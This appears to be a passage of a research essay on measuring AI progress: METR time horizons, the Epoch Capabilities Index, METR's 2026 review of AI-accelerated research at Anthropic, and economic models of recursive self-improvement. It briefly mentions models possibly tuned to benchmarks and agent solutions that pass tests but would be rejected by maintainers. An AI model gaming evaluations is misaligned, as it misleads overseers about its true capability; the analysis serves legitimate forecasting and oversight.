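To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and it is running out of them. Under the simplified formula, a model that completes 90% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of 72 hours, while one that completes 95% has a horizon of 152 hours. With 31 long tasks, that five-point difference is one or two tasks, so luck on those tasks can double the estimate.

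By early 2026, METR was struggling to measure the longest time horizons precisely. In January, Ajeya Cotra had forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. That made her forecast look too cautious with ten months of the year left, but the estimate's confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

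Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. METR has mostly estimated how long people would take instead. It had human timings for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January set, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November set are also estimates.

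Estimates of this kind could distort the trend if they were too generous for the longest tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the new pace. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. With that exception, it supports using METR's doubling time while treating any one model's horizon as a rough figure.

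### Whether progress accelerated in 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index depends less on any one set of tasks because it combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. It then gives each model the ability score that best fits that model's results. Epoch AI can compare two models that share no benchmarks through other models that share benchmarks with both. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Scores for older models are imprecise. For example, GPT-4's original score of 125.8 has an interval from about 115 to 133. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used a version of the index that Anthropic maintains.

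The index's pace nearly doubled in April 2024. Epoch AI estimates that growth in METR's horizons also sped up that October, but by only 40%. That is well short of the doubling in pace implied by a fall in doubling time from seven months to three and a half. Estimates of the size of the acceleration clearly depend on the data and the break date, so it was worth testing whether there had been any acceleration at all.

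Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this in April. It used the index, the logarithm of METR's horizons, a combined score for several maths benchmarks, and a score from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code under tight limits. The team fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This method counts against a curve that bends only to fit noise.

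There was strong evidence of acceleration on the first three measures. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, though, so the data cannot determine the growth rate precisely.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not aimed much recent reinforcement learning at that kind of work. We would therefore expect this result if reinforcement learning caused the acceleration elsewhere. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed. The other three measures are heavily weighted towards programming and maths, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply because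 a program can check the answer. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to other work.

#### A temporary gain or a new slope

*METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that the gain is temporary. When the paper appeared in early 2026, horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than those budgets.

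One version of this argument has already failed a test. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about two hours, so the extra training had not produced a sudden leap. But horizons had been growing faster, doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically. A steady increase in spending would produce this kind of faster growth, which could still slow when the increase ended.

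The 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update is the best evidence that the faster pace has lasted, since it comes two years after the first reasoning models. It is also shorter than Greenblatt's figure for 2025, though the comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between. Pretraining had also begun to improve quickly again in 2026, at least at OpenAI, and may have made up for fading gains from reinforcement learning. It is reasonable to expect the fast pace to continue into 2027, but there is a substantial chance of a slowdown when spending on reinforcement learning stops growing.

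### The gap between benchmarks and real work

The most serious objection to using horizons to forecast timelines is that METR measures them on the kind of work AI does best. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic grading. *How to game the METR plot* points out that developers train their models on such tasks for commercial reasons. It also notes that the original set had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably.

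METR accepts much of this, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. But it points to a follow-up study in other domains that found similar exponential trends starting from different levels. Kwa and colleagues had earlier scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as a novel situation or the need to coordinate in real time. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. On tasks under an hour, though, success rose by about 40 percentage points from the start of 2023 in both the messier and the cleaner group. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so the finding doesn't cover work as messy as original research.

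Automatic grading also passes work that people would reject. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, a collection of preliminary research, examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source software. It found that maintainers would not have merged about half of the recent agents' solutions that passed the tests. METR concludes that a naive reading of benchmark scores can exaggerate how useful agents are without more human feedback or better set-ups. An agent that can revise its code after a review might well get more of it accepted.

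The rise in horizons may be partly due to spending more compute on each attempt, a possibility discussed in AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). METR limits the tokens each agent may use and checks that the limit is high enough. The horizon is therefore closer to what a model can do with an adequate budget than to what it can do cheaply. A company planning to run thousands of agents needs to know both. In July, METR's Tom Cunningham surveyed ways to compare agents at different levels of spending.

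The November update tested models on harder-to-grade work. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use, and the staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Still, Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. METR has too few such tasks to estimate how fast models are improving on them.

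According to Faisal, OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the real tasks its employees give them than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original set. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success for work inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart using Epoch's index. Faisal gives Naam's company figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

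Some of that gap may come from differences in how well the people being timed know the code. METR's times are for people new to a project, and when it tested a few problems from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If OpenAI's times are for employees who know the code, that difference could account for much of the 33-fold gap, but it would not explain a gap that keeps growing.

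If the gap stayed fixed at 33-fold, or about five doublings, real work would trail METR's benchmark by about 18 months at the new pace. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short record, but if the difference persists, the delay will lengthen every year, and the benchmark's growth rate will be the wrong one for predicting when AI will automate research.

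## Anthropic in 2026: AI speeding up AI research

Benchmarks don't show how much AI helps with real research. The pace of progress at a company whose researchers use AI every day is more direct evidence, and Anthropic let METR examine its pace in the autumn of 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. The public evidence supports the doubling fairly well, but it supports the guess about AI's share much less, because Anthropic withheld METR's main reasons for it.

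### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It also saw data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model.

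The scores of unreleased models were especially useful because release dates give a late and incomplete record of progress. A company can use a model for months before selling it, or never sell it. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The team did not ask to try the unreleased models and worked only from records and interviews.

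METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

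METR has some independence from the companies it studies. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). But it needs the companies' goodwill for future access, and it said that criticising redactions could put that access at risk. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

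### Twice the earlier pace

METR's main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the earlier pace, the progress Anthropic made in the year to October 2026 would have taken almost two years.

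That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on what METR assumed about the spread of difficulty among the test questions, and other assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the public data alone cannot rule out a very small acceleration.

The assumptions matter so much partly because the best models now pass most of the tests in Anthropic's index. Under a logistic curve, the kind METR uses for time horizons, a rise from 95% to 98% on a test counts as much as a rise from 50% to 72%. A curve of another shape would give that three-point rise a different weight, and recent progress increasingly consists of such gains at already high scores.

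When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case comparing their scores would understate Anthropic's progress. It is also possible that Anthropic tuned its recent models to the tests in its own index, so that they gained more there than elsewhere. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right, and the 1.4 estimate deserves more attention than it has received.

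Most of the METR team judged that the true figure for well-specified tasks was around 2, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. If the new pace stayed constant, a milestone four years away at the old pace would be about three years away at 1.3 times that pace, two years at double, and 16 months at triple.

#### A single jump or a slow start

A single large jump can raise the average rate of progress. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored far above its predecessors and belonged to a new tier of larger models. If its size explained the jump, progress might have returned to its old pace afterwards. The jump would also explain why Anthropic's programmers suddenly produced more code, since a more capable model writes more code, whatever made it more capable. So even if code output and model scores rose together, the extra code may not have raised the scores.

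Anthropic's released models alone fit this account reasonably well, but its unreleased ones fit it less well because they kept improving quickly after Mythos Preview. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI means recursive self-improvement) notes that including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A speculative outside estimate of Mythos Preview's training compute, around 10^27 operations, puts the model roughly on the industry's long-run trend. The evidence now favours a lasting change over a single jump, though it covers only a year.

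Anthropic's slow start is harder to dismiss as an explanation. METR noted that Anthropic progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison. Epoch AI attributed the industry's 2024 speed-up to reasoning models, and nostalgebraist's comparison of the companies suggests that OpenAI got most of that benefit a year or more before Anthropic did. Some of Anthropic's acceleration may therefore be the delayed benefit of reasoning models. This would fit both the lower figure for all developers combined and METR's view that causes other than AI assistance played a large part in late 2025.

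### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this subjective estimate substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view, and one interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

AI could have such an effect by making ideas faster to try. Another researcher said that trying one used to take a day or two of programming, so people skipped many experiments that they now run. In this case AI is assisting researchers, whereas METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Staff did report "signs of life", meaning early evidence that it might soon be able to.

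METR's confident statement about training compute doesn't cover the compute used for experiments. Researchers test most ideas in experiments much smaller than a full training run, and a company can expand those experiments without using more compute to train its main models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do this. If AI lets researchers produce three times as many ideas worth testing, it is worth giving them more compute to test those ideas.

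Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting speed-up and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same ratio attributes 44% to AI labour and 36% to additional experiment compute.

The argument relies on inferring what Anthropic did from its incentives. Chips are scarce, and giving more of them to researchers leaves fewer for training the company's main models and serving customers, so Anthropic may have increased experiment compute by much less than Tadepalli assumes. The split also depends partly on how contributions are counted. If Anthropic ran more experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI caused the whole increase, though the increase also required chips.

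Davidson reasoned that labour at Anthropic had sped up while compute had not, and that progress had doubled anyway. If so, the result refutes economists who expect a fixed supply of compute to cancel most of the benefit of extra labour. But if Anthropic expanded its experiment compute along with its labour, the result doesn't refute them, and a shortage of chips could still stop the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) emphasises that METR foresaw no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

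How far to trust METR's 80% therefore depends on how far one trusts METR, and there is some reason to trust it. According to Mowshowitz, its staff did not begin with a belief in rapid acceleration. Greenblatt, an outside researcher who follows the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's staff changed their minds after seeing confidential data, so the data probably contained real evidence of acceleration. Still, METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that readers must rely on its judgement more than they should have to, so "a majority" is a safer summary of its finding than "80%".

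### How much faster researchers would have to work

Speeding up researchers doesn't necessarily speed up AI progress by the same amount, because researchers also need chips. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what change in labour would double progress. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The calculation assumes that capability rises steadily with each doubling of effective compute. By Forethought's figures, compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, which is about 2.2 and 1.6 doublings, or 3.8 in total. Progress at twice that pace would require about 7.5 doublings a year. If compute still supplies only 2.2 of them, efficiency gains must supply the other 5.3, which is 3.4 times as many as before. Cotra assumes that efficiency gains account for more of past progress, so they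 need to come only 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

Next comes the link from methods to labour. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard tool in economics for combining two inputs:

speed of progress in methods ∝ labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

She sets a at 0.5, which makes labour and compute equally important. If experiment compute grows no faster than before, labour must rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so making methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times the labour. The table shows how the result changes with a.

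| Labour's weight, a | Labour needed for methods to improve twice as fast | Labour needed for methods to improve three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7-fold | 4.8-fold |
| 0.55 | 3.5-fold | 7.4-fold |
| 0.5 | 4-fold | 9-fold |
| 0.3 | 10-fold | 39-fold |

Finally, Cotra accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers make the easier discoveries first, so each further gain takes more work. Growth in staff and compute used to offset this and keep progress steady. At double the pace, researchers use up the easier ideas twice as fast, while Anthropic hires people at roughly its old rate. The help from AI must therefore keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary increase after several months of this is perhaps tenfold, though it could plausibly be much larger or smaller.

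A tenfold increase here means that each researcher does everything ten times as fast, including reading, thinking and talking to colleagues. Having ten times as many researchers would add less, because they would duplicate one another's work and spend much of their time coordinating. The calculation assumes that AI labour doubled the pace by itself. If a tenfold speed-up of researchers seems implausible, that is a reason to think the acceleration was smaller or that something else contributed to it.

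If experiment compute grew by the same factor as labour, Cotra's formula would require only a two- to threefold increase in each, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Her tenfold figure therefore depends more on the assumption that experiment compute stayed on its previous trend than on the exact weight given to labour. Outsiders have no figures to check that assumption.

### Staff estimates and merged code

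Cotra notes that her figure matches what Anthropic's employees say. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff voted with emoji reactions on how much the best internal model sped up their work. The average in October was about 12-fold. In Cotra's formula, a 12-fold increase in labour makes progress about 2.2 times as fast as before. This assumes that compute and methods contributed equally to past progress, and it doesn't allow for new ideas getting harder to find.

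The match is weaker support than it looks. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and had already found problems with a more formal survey of Anthropic staff. Its review in May found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor (METR, 2026). Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. Earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are difficult to get.

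Even an honest and accurate answer can overstate how much AI speeds up research. Someone who now runs twelve experiments in the time one used to take will report a 12-fold speed-up. But the researcher would have run one of the twelve anyway, probably the most promising, and the other eleven previously weren't worth the effort.

Anthropic had published a lower figure in the spring, a fourfold gain in productivity with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Greenblatt, argues that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic should be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but technical staff who could do four hours of work every hour without tiring. Greenblatt thought a gain of that size very unlikely and put the true one at about 1.55-fold, with low confidence. Under Cotra's formula, a 1.55-fold gain would raise the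 pace to only 12% above normal. If both Greenblatt's spring guess and Cotra's autumn one are right, the boost from AI grew more than sixfold in about half a year.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024, a measure that does not rely on anyone's impressions. Writing code is only part of research, so Kwa (2026) calculated what this increase implies for research output under several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. For example, if coding and other work count equally and combine as in Cotra's formula, eight times the code yields √8 (about 2.8) times the research.

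A strict bottleneck would have prevented the eightfold rise in code output. Suppose that coding took half of a researcher's time and that every piece of code needed a fixed amount of thought. Even instant coding would then only double the time available for thinking, and so at most double the code. Because output rose eightfold, either coding took up far more than half the time, or researchers found uses for code that needed less thought per line.

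A third possibility is that the additional code is worth less. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. This is doubtful because AI models tend to write at length, and people tend to write code they could have done without when it takes little effort. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Kwa's note described testing more product ideas at lower cost and finding good ones about as often as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR also disagree with the modelling. If only half of the additional code were as valuable as the old code, the total would equal 4.5 times the old output, and the gain in the equal-weights example would fall to about 2.1.

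With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, methods improve twice as fast once labour rises about 3.5-fold. That is far below Cotra's tenfold figure, partly because it doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. The code figure from the spring is consistent with a 3.5-fold speed-up by October but does little to support a tenfold one. An estimate of three- to tenfold for October seems reasonable, with the lower half of that range more likely if Anthropic gave its researchers much more compute.

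METR found limits in AI's work on the most important parts of training, which is another reason to doubt the highest estimates. If AI made half of a project's work instantaneous but didn't speed up the other half, and neither half could replace the other, the project would go only twice as fast. For researchers to work ten times as fast on every project, AI would have to cut nine tenths of the time from each one, including from the parts it still does badly.

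### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the risks of stronger models, attaches consequences to these estimates. It includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the July 2026 version sets two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up must plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

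Anthropic's public risk report of August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, as Brinsa recounts. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

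Anthropic's position then changed quickly. In early November, it told investors in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's assessment appeared on November 5, and Cotra wrote the next day that the company seemed to have met the threshold already.

The policy's baseline makes this hard to judge. METR's ratio of 1.9 compares recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If progress was slow for part of METR's period, the ratio under the policy could be lower than 1.9. Tadepalli's argument about experiment compute is also relevant to the second condition, though the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause. Whether the threshold has been met is a close call on observed data. The case is much stronger on expected progress, because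 AI's help was still growing in October, though whether the speed-up will lead to further speed-ups is a separate question.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes regularly publishing figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. The compute figures would help settle the dispute over experiments if they separated experiments from the main training runs and went back to 2025, before the acceleration began. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations a permanent place inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

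## Growth models of whether the speed-up sustains itself

Anthropic's faster progress in 2026 would matter much more for timelines if the speed-up sustained itself. Economists who have built growth models of this broadly agree that, for this to happen, better AI must add research effort faster than new improvements become harder to find. It is unclear whether AI research meets this condition. Published estimates fall on both sides, and the data are worst on the most disputed question, how far AI researchers could get without more chips for experiments.

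### The condition for an explosion in software alone

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the condition with a toy model. One AI researcher occupies all the available chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers then need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many of them would fit into eight months.

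Progress therefore speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice the work of the one before. Economists express this with a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. To double efficiency once, cumulative input has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Meanwhile, the AI workforce has doubled, which halves the time that work takes:

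length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Days until software is 32 times as efficient | Days until it is about 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 84 | 99 |
| 1 | 1 | 150 | 300 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 296 | 1,605 |

With r = 2, the doublings take 30, 21 and 15 days, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after 102 days. Physical limits would prevent that, so r would have to fall at some point. With r = 1, efficiency doubles every 30 days indefinitely. With r = 0.7, the doublings take 30, 40 and 54 days, so progress slows.

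Even a speed-up that fizzles could be fast for a while, because the value of r determines only what happens after the initial jump in speed. Forethought notes that a roughly 30-fold gain in the first year is perhaps similar to the current yearly improvement in the best AI systems, which comes from more and better chips as well as better software. The starting speed depends on how many AI researchers a company can run, and the chips that trained a model can run an enormous number of copies of it. As a ballpark figure, Forethought suggests that full automation might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two months.

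The formula also assumes that AI already does all the research, which was not yet true at Anthropic in October 2026. A model by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) is more useful for partial automation. In that model, AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. The formula holds r constant and leaves out the effort a larger workforce wastes on duplicated work. It also assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately, without a training run, and that research requires only thinking, with no wait for chips to run experiments.

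### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human research effort has grown. Forethought relies most on an Epoch AI study of image recognition, which measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and gave a central estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. A cruder comparison for algorithms in general implies an r of 4, because their median efficiency grew 28% a year while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew about 7%.

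Forethought then raises these figures because efficiency studies miss improvements that let a model do something new, and most also miss gains made after the main training run. Each omission might justify up to doubling r, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. But the historical gains came while researchers had more chips to experiment with every year, so Forethought lowers its range to 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware.

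*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites a later estimate by Davidson and Thomas Houlden of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last at the bottom of that range, and 0.6 times as long at the top. The paper puts the chance that software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%. That is reasonable given such a wide range, but the reduction for fixed hardware is a judgement, not a measurement. Someone who gives experiments twice as much weight as Forethought does could put most of the range below 1.

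### A calibration from July 2026

In July 2026, METR's Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham announced a paper with seven other economists. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents AI progress as a network of arrows from inputs to outputs. The strength of each arrow is the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. Multiplying the strengths of the arrows around a loop gives the loop's strength, and adding the loops' strengths gives the total. If the total exceeds 1, progress speeds up even when human labour and compute stay fixed.

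For the loop in which better methods produce better models, which then help find better methods, the condition comes down to three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is close to r, except that effort here includes compute for experiments as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both grow about threefold a year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index. Past models gained about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute, or 4.5 points per doubling, and they assume that better methods raise scores as much as more compute does.

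The economists had almost no direct evidence of how much research effort rises with each index point. They calculated that for the loop to sustain itself, effort would have to rise by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in the spring of 2026. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, the gain over those 16 points would need to have been almost 12-fold.

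The calibration is easier to compare with Forethought's model when both use doublings. At 15% per point, the 4.5 points from one doubling of efficiency also double research effort. Forethought assumes this happens automatically, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. At 9% per point, each doubling of efficiency adds only about 48% to research effort, but the next doubling requires twice as much effort as the last. If larger teams wasted no effort, each doubling would take about 1.35 times as long as the one before, the same as with r = 0.7.

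The true gain per point could well have been below 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is very likely too high, and it was for Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model. The gain is also in labour alone. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, a 9% gain per point would raise total research effort by only about 5% per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The paper lists several estimates of how fast efficiency grows, and whether the speed-up sustains itself depends on which one is used. The threshold rises to 18% if efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, as one study found for pretraining at the largest scale. It falls to 7% with an Epoch AI estimate of tenfold a year for all of training, and then even the 9% gain is enough. The economists use the conventional figure of threefold, but it comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, and they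 know that research effort has since grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort rose faster for the same progress, the return would be lower and the threshold higher.

An average since early 2025 also hides any recent increase in the gain per point, which has probably risen. The 12-fold speed-up in Anthropic's informal October polls would match the threshold if the company's best internal model were only 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but that model was probably further ahead. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham add that they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities", because none of the evidence for a bottleneck is overwhelming.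 The calibration therefore gives some reason to doubt that the loop was sustaining itself in mid-2026, but very little reason to think it won't later.

### Whether scarce compute stops the loop

The main objection to a software explosion is that ideas need testing. AI could supply the equivalent of a million extra researchers, but if each idea needs a large experiment and the number of chips is fixed, most of those researchers will be waiting to run their experiments.

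How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimises its costs raises its compute per researcher by σ per cent. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the standard formula

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

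where F is research effort, K is compute for research, L is labour from people and AI, and γ sets the weight of compute. At σ = 1, it becomes the Cobb-Douglas formula that Cotra used for Anthropic. The table shows how much research effort grows when labour grows and compute doesn't, with equal weights.

| σ | Labour grows 10-fold | Labour grows 100-fold | Labour grows 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
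| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 2 | 4.3-fold | 30-fold | 2,550-fold |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. Progress could then accelerate indefinitely only if past discoveries made new ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. When σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r would have to exceed 2, the top of Forethought's range, instead of 1. When σ is above 1, the usual condition that r exceed 1 applies.

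#### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 company-years of data. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that decade. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, the two inputs are good substitutes. This method gave σ = 2.58, well above what an explosion requires.

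The second version defines the compute input differently. A researcher working on a leading model may need experiments close to its size, and leading models have grown enormously. This version therefore counts how many near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute for its main training runs. The resulting estimate was σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get more experiments.

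The estimates disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. The first estimate uses the price of compute, so it treats companies as buying much more of something that had become cheaper, as they would if it could substitute for labour. The second uses the price of a frontier experiment, so it treats them as spending more on something whose price was rising faster than wages, which suggests they couldn't replace it with labour.

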